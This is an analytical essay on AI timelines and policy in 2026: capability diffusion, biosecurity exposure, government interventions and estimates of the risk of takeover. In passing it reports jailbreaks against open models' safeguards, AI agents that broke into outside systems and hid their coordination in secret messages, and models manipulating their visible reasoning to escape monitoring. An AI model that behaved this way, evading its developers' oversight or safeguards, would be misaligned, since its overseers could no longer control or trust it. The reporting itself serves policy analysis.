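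The model treats AI and the other technologies as separate, which is its biggest weakness on the question of diffusion. AI can help people design a pathogen or attack a power grid, so *r* depends on which models exist and who has them. It probably rises as open models improve, and a pause in AI development would limit that rise. McAleese's main recommendation, to slow down dangerous technologies in general and speed up protective ones, partly addresses this. It would reduce the outside risk without reducing the time available for alignment work.

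### What defenders did with five months

The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this window an *adaptation buffer*. When a capability appears first in a few closed models, everyone else has a warning and a chance to act before it is widely available. AISI similarly describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

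In cybersecurity, defenders have already had one such chance. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software entirely by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers consider similarly strong at building such attacks.

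Z.ai also gave defenders a little extra time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the model's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. But in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had independently found that the earlier GLM-5.2 helped with attacks despite its safeguards.

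Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they have the repaired software. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before it ships them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out the vulnerabilities from these fixes and build working attacks on six releases, using about $1,000 of computing power each time. A published fix can therefore help attackers until it reaches users' computers. Defenders who find thousands of vulnerabilities in five months also need a faster way to deliver the fixes.

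A longer timeline would give software companies time to speed up the delivery of repairs and replace old code that is hard to secure. It would also bring new attacks, because each generation of closed models starts another race to repair software before the models' capabilities spread. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were urging organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that governments no longer expect to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals.

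Diffusion can also help defenders directly. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need advanced tools too, and should not depend on a few companies for access. The argument has some force because those volunteers maintain widely used code. Critics reply that a developer can hardly enforce safeguards once other people can alter the model. Gan's result that full openness would slow the race also favors publishing, but it does not account for misuse.

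On balance, the five months between Mythos Preview and its first open-weight rival were useful, because someone with access to the better model could act at once. A short timeline keeps that kind of delay but removes the years in which slower organisations, such as a hospital that can't easily replace its computers, would have caught up.

### Biology needs a longer buffer

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. The nonprofit SaferAI found the model only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in dual-use biology, which covers knowledge useful to both doctors and attackers. Answers to such questions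 may still not enable anyone to make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

Researchers at Forethought think a longer timeline would give more people years in which they could make a biological weapon, but would also make governments more likely to have laws and technical defences in place by the time AI became very capable. They only weakly expect wider diffusion of AI to be good overall.

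Biology differs from software mainly in how long defences take. A company can send out a software update in days, but a new drug or vaccine must first go through trials on people, which usually take years. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new cyber capability and a new biological one each become public six months after first appearing in a closed model. Suppose also that defences are ready one year after that first appearance for the cyber capability and six years after it for the biological one. The cyber capability would then be public for six months before defences were ready, and the biological one for five and a half years.

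| | Stronger AI in 1 year | In 4 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: years exposed without defences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cyber: years exposed with defences | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Biology: years exposed without defences | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Biology: years exposed with defences | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If stronger AI arrives in one year instead of four, the world spends three fewer years without defences against biological threats. The earlier arrival helps less with cyber threats, because defences against them already work during those years. The argument that a short timeline limits exposure therefore applies mostly to biology. It is one of the better arguments for an early arrival because it applies to the choice between 2027 and 2030.

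This benefit is limited, though. If the risk of a biological catastrophe without defences were 0.5 per cent a year, about fifteen times Ord's average for engineered pandemics, three more years without them would add 1.5 percentage points of risk. By McAleese's guess, alignment research in those three years would lower the risk from AI by three points. Earlier AI would also save at most three years, because even superintelligent AI would need time to test a vaccine on people and build the factories to make it. More funding could also shorten the six years without AI arriving sooner.

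### AI in industry and the armed forces

Forethought wrote in January 2026 that if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, governments and most industries outside software would still be making only limited use of AI. By 2035, they would have had a decade to get used to models at least as good as today's, and by 2045 AI would probably be deeply integrated into the economy. If an AI tried to take control in 2027, AI systems would control fewer power stations, banks and weapons than in 2035 or 2045.

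This advantage is shrinking. In December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that critical infrastructure in the United States was rapidly coming to rely on AI for its core functions, and that companies were adopting AI faster than anyone could protect against the risks. If they are right, then even if advanced AI arrived in 2027, AI would already be in use, with little protection, in places where a failure could do serious damage.

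More adoption can also make institutions better at handling AI. Forethought suggests that governments with years of practice might make better decisions and be readier to use more advanced systems. Those years would also bring AI-written propaganda, which could make it harder to agree on good policies. An army that has used limited AI systems for ten years has probably learned where they fail, but it may also be unable to fight without them. An army that receives very capable AI in 2027 doesn't yet depend on AI but lacks that experience, and it may feel pressure to install the system quickly if its rivals have the same one.

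A faster takeoff could make war more or less likely. Forethought notes that if takeoff is very sudden, one country might gain an unbeatable lead before its rivals realise they have a reason to fight. A very slow takeoff would give governments more time to negotiate treaties.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, and think this will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and say that resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, is the most neglected and has to become central. Their view is somewhat reassuring if timelines are short, because armies and industries would still take years to adopt the new AI and could add safeguards as they did. But the people who build resilience work in the same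 slow organisations, and an attacker with a downloaded model can act without waiting for them.

Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what the foundation calls "societal resilience". Over ten years, that could pay for vaccine factories, better hospital computers and the staff to run them. In the thirteen months to the end of 2027, much of it would probably go unspent or go to existing organisations, because nobody can build a factory or train its staff that quickly.

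## Does urgency make governments act, and act well?

Supporters of short timelines also expect a close deadline to make governments act, because a minister can more easily put off dealing with a danger that experts expect in 2045 than one they expect next year. This assumes both that a near date gets a government's attention and that an attentive government produces safeguards. But a government alarmed by a near date can instead try to build the most powerful AI before its rivals do.

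### Why a half-alert government may race

In 2025 Gideon Futerman, who studies how states might respond to superintelligent AI, described three ways in which the American government might come to slow AI down:

1. Everyday worries, such as job losses, deepfakes and harm to children, turn voters against AI, and politicians follow them.
2. Officials come to fear AI itself as a threat to human survival.
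3. Officials conclude that superintelligent AI would endanger national security whoever built it, including their own side.

Which of these can happen depends on how alert the government is, meaning roughly how seriously officials take superintelligent AI and the decisive advantage it might give one country. The first two can work even when officials are barely alert. Futerman thinks Britain's AI Security Institute came about this way, because politicians worried about catastrophe without making it a top priority.

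Half-alert officials see what their country could gain from AI and begin to treat it as a matter of national survival, which scholars of international relations call *securitisation*. A government that thinks this way feels entitled to take exceptional measures and override other interests, including voters' worries about their jobs. It also tends to see a rival country, in this case China, as the threat, so it treats the danger from AI itself as a reason to build it first. Futerman calls this dangerous middle stage the "AGI awakeness valley of doom". Only fully alert officials understand that the winner could lose control of what it built, and they may then support strong measures such as a treaty.

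In the valley, only the national security argument can still slow AI down, and it could easily fail. One version relies on deterrence, with each country threatening to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. That fails if a country can hide its data centres or doubts that its rival would risk a war. The historical record is mixed. American officials understood the danger of nuclear weapons after the Second World War, but the Baruch Plan to put the weapons under international control failed. In 1972, however, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences because both thought the limits made them safer.

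In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) give the theory behind the national security argument. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect that racing to build it would risk war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. Two rivals who understand this would each rather hold back if the other does. This makes their situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather race whatever the other does.

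Some invented payoffs show how a half-alert government could mistake one for the other.

| The government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, as a half-alert government sees it | 5 | 1 |
| Race, as a fully alert government sees it | 3 | 1 |

The half-alert government values winning alone at 5, so racing looks better whatever its rival does. The fully alert government values winning alone at only 3, because it might lose control of the AI. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, it holds back too when 4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one half. If it values winning alone at 2, *p* only needs to be above one third.

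So even a government that fully understands the danger will race if it doesn't trust its rival enough. This is why Futerman wants absolute priority given to verification, the means for countries to check each other's promises.

Other researchers reach compatible conclusions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

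The valley depends on officials learning about the prize before the danger. If they learned about the danger first, racing might never look attractive to them. Futerman also admits that "awakeness" is a confused concept that treats several beliefs as one, and that even people in AI safety disagree about whether superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. Still, the argument shows why urgency is risky, since a short timeline could push a government into the valley quickly and leave it no time to get out.

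### The slower path through jobs and everyday harms

Longer timelines could help governments act for a different reason. If AI spreads through the economy for years before it becomes superintelligent, many people will lose jobs to it, fall for AI scams or worry about its effect on their children. They could form a broad coalition that votes for restrictions, even if most of them never think about human extinction. Similarly, public fears that were not always about survival slowed nuclear power, human gene editing and genetically modified crops in Europe.

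A smaller version of this coalition already exists. On 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data centre construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the halt as a pause to keep humanity safe. Construction would stop until Congress passed a law protecting privacy, civil rights and workers' livelihoods as well as safety. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If so, politicians could redirect it towards other limits on AI, or calm it with lower electricity bills.

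The coalition needs elections as well as time. Americans elected a new Congress in November 2026 and won't elect another until November 2028. If AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, people who lose their jobs to AI next year will not have been able to vote on the issue in a federal election by then. If full automation comes at the end of 2030, they will have had two chances. Protests, strikes and lobbying can work faster than elections, but politicians respond to them partly because an election is coming.

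This path has a serious weakness even with plenty of time, because people who fear for their jobs object to companies using AI and may not care what a developer does inside its own laboratory. A law that restricted only the sale of AI systems could leave a company free to privately automate its research, the step that matters most for the timeline. The coalition would protect against catastrophe only if someone persuaded its members to care about AI development too.

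### What got Washington's attention

Throughout 2025, the American government promised to leave the AI industry alone, but in 2026 it began to intervene. Four episodes can test both theories.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Prompt | How quickly | Position in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on access to models before release | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | 8 weeks | In force |
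| 12 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A report of a way around one model's safeguards | 10 days after the order | Ended on 30 June |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | AI agents breaking into outside systems | Within about 2 months | Not law |
| 16 October | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill | The company's lobbying since June | 4 months | Not law |

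Officials and legislators took these steps mainly in response to what models had already done, and none of the steps was a response to a forecast. Amodei says it was hard in earlier years to convince policymakers of where AI was heading, because it then looked like a consumer app. In his view, Mythos Preview changed that by proving that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence".

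That weakens the claim that a near date gets attention. A shorter timeline brings alarming demonstrations sooner and closer together, but a longer one would also bring them and leave more time to respond to each.

### An order with a voluntary framework

Eight weeks is very fast for a government, and the order could have been stricter. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a May draft that Trump did not sign. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

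The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then offer the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence.

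The order probably did have some lasting benefit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the government's test as scaffolding for a mandatory system, which would also need to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The order also created a clearinghouse, which started work in mid-July, where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. Defenders had only about five months before an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview, so faster repairs are a useful safeguard whatever happens to the rest of the order.

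The order's purpose was competitive as well as protective. It commits the government to "global AI dominance" and doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so a government could follow it fully and still race as hard as before.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

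The reported cause, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), was that Amazon had shown the administration a way around a model's safeguards, and the White House worried that China could get access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models for weaknesses like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

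The department ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the two had been fighting over military uses of Claude, and doubts that officials were seriously frightened by the model. A grudge may be part of the explanation, but OpenAI, which had no such feud with the administration, also released GPT-5.6 to only a small group on 26 June at the government's request. The Center for American Progress'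 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is harshly critical of Trump, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos 5.

The effect on future releases may last longer than the controls did. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

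The government has described its role inconsistently. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". About two weeks later, a White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

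In Futerman's terms, this looks like a government on the edge of the valley. The day the controls ended, the head of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials restricted who could use the models, especially foreigners, but left Anthropic free to train better ones. Lutnick presented the approval as a way to strengthen American leadership. Stratfor, which RANE owns, warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. A government that believed this would have a reason to drop the restrictions. The episode delayed some products but did not slow the race to build the next model.

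### A ban and a weaker bill

Congress moved more slowly. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors cite the summer's break-ins in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. They describe more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and coordinated through secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover.

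This is the clearest attempt at restraint of the four. Its sponsors name AI itself as the danger, and would make international agreements against superintelligence official American policy. Sanders had announced the data centre bill in March, so people with everyday worries and people who fear extinction already share a leader. The superintelligence bill has not yet produced any safeguard.

If the bill passed, its wording would cause trouble. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably qualify. A judge would have to decide whether Congress had banned a future danger or products that hundreds of millions of people use. Individuals who broke the law could face up to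 20 years in prison.

The leaked Anthropic draft has the opposite problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

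California's SB 53 uses similar thresholds to define the risks that companies must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft bill uses them to limit when the government may act, which is a much weaker use. If Anthropic described the June demonstration accurately, officials could not have withdrawn Fable 5 under the draft. The limit would have prevented what may well have been an overreaction, but it would also make it hard to stop a model when the evidence is serious and nobody can prove that the danger is imminent.

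Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim's main worry is that lawmakers are unusually willing to act now, and a weak law could use up that willingness. The draft would also override some state laws, so it could remove existing safeguards while adding new ones. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates complained.

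The draft has one advantage over the June controls, which is that it would set out the government's power in law. Anthropic had asked for this on the day it lost access to its models. Whether that power would make the public safer depends on how strict a standard Congress sets.

### The kind of warning matters

Futerman argues that a frightening incident leads to restraint only if people blame the AI. If they blame terrorists, China or careless engineering, those who want to go faster can argue that good actors need AI to stop bad ones. There was one warning of each kind during the year.

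Mythos Preview alarmed officials because people might use it to attack American systems. Within ten weeks, the government had issued an executive order and forced two models off the market. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems by themselves, which suggests a danger from the AI itself. More than four months later, the main federal response is the White House Accord, which has no legal force. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so he was evidently aware of superintelligence but saw it as a source of national pride.

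This fits Futerman's theory quite well, though there is a simpler explanation. The federal government could already use export controls to keep technology away from foreigners, but it had no comparable power to deal with a model that disobeys its developer. Even a worried president would have had to ask Congress for one. Two incidents are too few to show which explanation is right.

Some European lawmakers saw Washington's ability to switch off a model as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. An American emergency measure may therefore have given another government a reason to join the race. Germany took a more protective step by setting up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Neither Europe's institutes nor its calls for independence would slow the leading American companies.

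### Rules written in a hurry

Officials designed the June order around the scare they had just had, which is a common flaw in emergency policy. The classified test covers only hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone design a pathogen or could take over AI research. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

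The order also has a gap for models used only inside a company, where short timelines make the danger greatest. Developers offer the government access in the weeks before they plan to release a model to partners. If a company kept a model to itself and used it to automate AI research, there would be no release date, so the 30 days might never begin. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants the government to require incident reports, see how companies use models internally and have a way to respond before the next major incident.

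Secrecy makes the framework harder to fix. The administration finished it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials had still not published it in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with other governments. British government testers had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and a framework that ended such cooperation would remove a safeguard that already worked. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test could help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules on who gets access.

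Officials can also abuse discretion that they exercise in secret. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that, before an election, chooses the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic one. The White House could also hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a company that fears it has a reason to please the president, whether or not that makes its models safer.

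A slower process would probably have caught some of these mistakes. Outside experts could have noticed that the test left out biology, and a court could have reviewed the reasons for withdrawing Fable 5. Congress could give a regulator faster procedures and still require public rules and a right of appeal. But it would have to write that law before the emergency, and a short timeline may not leave enough time.

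Using a forecast to justify a law can also backfire if the date passes and nothing dramatic happens. Even if Lifland and colleagues' odds for AI that can automate all white-collar work are exactly right, there is a 35 to 65 per cent chance that no such AI will exist when 2028 begins. A politician who had justified a law by saying that it had to pass before 2028 would then look foolish.

One missed date should only modestly reduce a careful person's confidence in the forecasters. Suppose a senator is 50 per cent confident that they know what they are doing. If they do, the milestone has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and if they don't, it has a 10 per cent chance. If 2027 ends without it, the senator's confidence should fall to about 36 per cent. Opponents of the law would probably demand a much bigger drop, and might repeal useful rules along with the unnecessary ones.

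Lawmakers can reduce this drawback by tying duties to what models can do instead of to a date. The June order does this for hacking, since the National Security Agency's threshold applies whenever a model reaches it. A similar rule for automated AI research could start by requiring tests and reports, and tighten when a company's own models began doing most of its research. The rule would still be useful if that happened in 2030, and lawmakers could pass it without agreeing on the date.

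## Do the gains outweigh the losses, and would they justify speeding AI up?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from January 2026, is the fullest attempt to add up the effects of AI arriving early. It compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and 2035 looks best. But its total leaves out the risk that AI takes control. The futures also differ in much more than the date, so the comparison can't show whether anyone should speed AI up.

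### Forethought's sum

The two authors, who appear in the table of estimates as Mia and Will, each estimate the chance of a future close to the best possible one. They multiply four probabilities. Each assumes that AI has not taken over and that the earlier steps on the list went well:

1. No group of fewer than 20 people ends up with nearly all of the world's resources.
2. No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, kills everyone or does civilisation lasting damage.
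3. Enough of the people with power have "good-enough values", meaning values that careful reflection would turn into the right ones.
4. Those people do reflect carefully, and manage to strike deals with people who hold other values.

| | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
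| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and deals | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For 2027, Mia's total is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21, and Will's is 0.801 × 0.985 × 0.160 × 0.345 = 0.044. The bottom row gives the totals that Forethought published. Mia's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, but correcting this doesn't change the order of the years. Mia and Will both give 2035 the highest total, 29 per cent above 2027 for Mia and 54 per cent above it for Will.

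Mia's estimate for concentration of power shows how gains and losses can offset each other. Mia guesses that if the United States gained an unchallengeable lead, the risk of a coup there would be 22 per cent on the 2027 timeline, 10 per cent in 2035 and 7 per cent in 2045. The risk falls because a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world make coups harder. But the later AI arrives, the likelier China is to gain such a lead, and Mia thinks that would bring extreme concentration of power about half the time. With an 85 per cent chance of an American lead and a 10 per cent chance of a Chinese one, the total risk for 2027 is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 per cent. For 2035 those chances are 55 and 30 per cent, so the total is 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50, or about 21 per cent. Between the two dates, the risk from an American coup falls by 13 percentage points and the risk from a Chinese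 lead rises by 10.

Good-enough values matter most to the comparison between 2027 and 2035. On their own, they make 2035 look 14 per cent better in Mia's estimate and 22 per cent better in Will's. Reflection and deals add 10 per cent for Mia and 21 for Will, and concentration of power adds 5 and 8. Mia calls the figures for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about reflection. Will also gives some weight to the idea that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism have good-enough values, which helps explain why his totals are much lower.

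Someone who wants to avoid tyranny and catastrophe, and does not insist on a near-best future, can ignore values and reflection. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 then shrinks to 4 per cent on Mia's figures and 6 per cent on Will's, while 2045 comes out about 3 per cent worse than 2027. Differences this small mean little because the inputs are guesses. The paper says that a slightly different model, or estimates made "on a different day", could easily have ranked 2027 first.

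### Adding the risk of AI takeover

Comparing the three dates properly requires multiplying each total by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. For 2027 to match 2035, that chance would have to be about 1.3 times as high in 2027 as in 2035 on Mia's figures, and more than 1.5 times as high on Will's. But Forethought thinks takeover is probably more likely on short timelines.

The apparent lead of 2027 over 2045 could reverse. Will's totals for the two years are so close that 2045 wins if the chance of avoiding takeover is even 4 per cent higher then, for example 62.4 per cent instead of 60. Mia's corrected figures require a larger improvement, from 60 to about 80 per cent. So 2027 may well come last of the three.

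Forethought mainly asked where effort does the most good. If a future without takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet this condition. It advises donors to think more about 2035, and tentatively suggests 2045 to people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover.

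That advice can't be used to judge which world is better. A doctor can save more lives in an epidemic than in an ordinary year, but that is not a reason to want an epidemic.

### Why an advantage may be no reason to hurry

Even if 2027 had ranked first, that would not mean people should speed AI up. The advantages might come from whatever made AI easy to build. If so, hurrying would not produce them.

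To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the easy kind, AI can learn most of what it needs from human writing, so it is quick to build and fairly easy to align. In the hard kind, AI is slower to build and harder to align. AI arrives early in 80 per cent of the easy worlds and 20 per cent of the hard ones, and an early arrival adds 5 percentage points of risk in both.

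| | Risk in an easy world | Risk in a hard world | Average risk among worlds with this arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | 15% | 45% | 21% |
| AI arrives late | 10% | 40% | 34% |

A forecaster would be right that worlds where AI arrives early are safer on average, since most of them are easy worlds. But a company that sped AI up would add 5 points of risk in either kind of world, because speeding AI up can't turn a hard world into an easy one.

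Hurrying can also destroy the advantage it is meant to secure. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed earlier attempts to get ahead. DeepMind thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's own language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small startups soon matched its image generator. Alexander concluded that nobody had gained a commanding lead and everyone had lost time. The field has grown since then, and investors have paid for far more chips. A company that hurries to finish while it has few competitors may attract more of them.

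The opposite response is to use today's advantages by slowing down now. If only a few companies lead, they can agree on limits now. If today's models reason in language that people can read, researchers can spend longer studying them before companies build less readable ones.

One reply is that a careful company should save its lead for later, when extra time for safety research is worth more. This is the better choice if *kv* is above 1, where *v* is how many times more valuable a month is later than now, and *k* is the chance that the company will still have its lead and use it for safety. If a late month is worth five early ones, *k* has to be above 20 per cent. It might not be that high. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubted that companies racing today would turn into "model citizens" when the stakes rose. And if the late months have already begun, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest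 they might have, the company has no reason to keep saving its lead.

Alexander also described a "fire alarm" argument for speed, which holds that faster progress early on might produce a frightening incident years before superintelligence, leaving the world time to respond. The break-ins of 2026 have already provided several such incidents, so going faster now would reduce the time left to act on them.

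Speeding AI up makes sense only if the speed itself causes the gain and the gain is larger than the loss of preparation time. Less exposure to engineered pandemics comes closest to meeting both conditions, because it depends directly on when AI can provide a defence. But on the earlier figures, that gain was at most half of what McAleese expected from the alignment research that would be lost. I don't think the gains justify speeding AI up, unless the danger from sources other than AI is much greater than in those estimates.

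### What OpenAI wanted in 2023, and what it says now

The idea that companies should use up spare computing power early comes from OpenAI's 2023 remark about short timelines and slow takeoff. But OpenAI never argued for going as fast as possible throughout. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* also called for leading developers to slow down together at critical moments, and suggested that they might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models.

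The company's releases looked less gradual. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that a gradual approach would mean releasing one model, then waiting until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

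By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was giving a different reason for speed. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against threats from other AI, such as hacking, engineered pathogens and agents that pursue their own goals. He says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but adds that this doesn't make a great acceleration the right collective choice.

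Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards for continued development. Until such standards exist, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He is cautious partly because OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning to check for bad behaviour. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing out the steps.

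The defence argument is stronger than the old overhang argument because the attacks are real, but it mostly supports giving defenders the best existing models. Pachocki says there is a narrow window for using them to secure critical systems. Defenders have already found software flaws faster than they can get fixes to users, and a smarter model wouldn't automatically solve that. Every rival can also say it must keep going to stay at the frontier, which doesn't show that the race between them is good.

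### Amodei: slow down while ahead

Amodei thinks developers and governments can make the risks of building AI "very small" through their choices, including how fast they go. He opposes a complete halt but is convinced that companies have to slow down now. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, which help preserve the lead that makes a slowdown possible.

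Under the law Amodei proposes, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks this would be dangerous for any company to do. He doesn't object to using AI to make chips run more efficiently or help filter training data, as companies have done for years.

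The plan works if the time needed for safety is shorter than the American lead. Lifland expects safety to take many years and thinks the lead over China is much shorter than that. The two disagree more about how hard alignment is than about whether speed is dangerous. A country that is six months ahead can manage alone if alignment takes another six months, but no country has a long enough lead to do so if it takes ten years.

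### The AI Futures Project: pause soon and negotiate

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. As Lifland explains, American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international deal. The United States would resume only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened. It would go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

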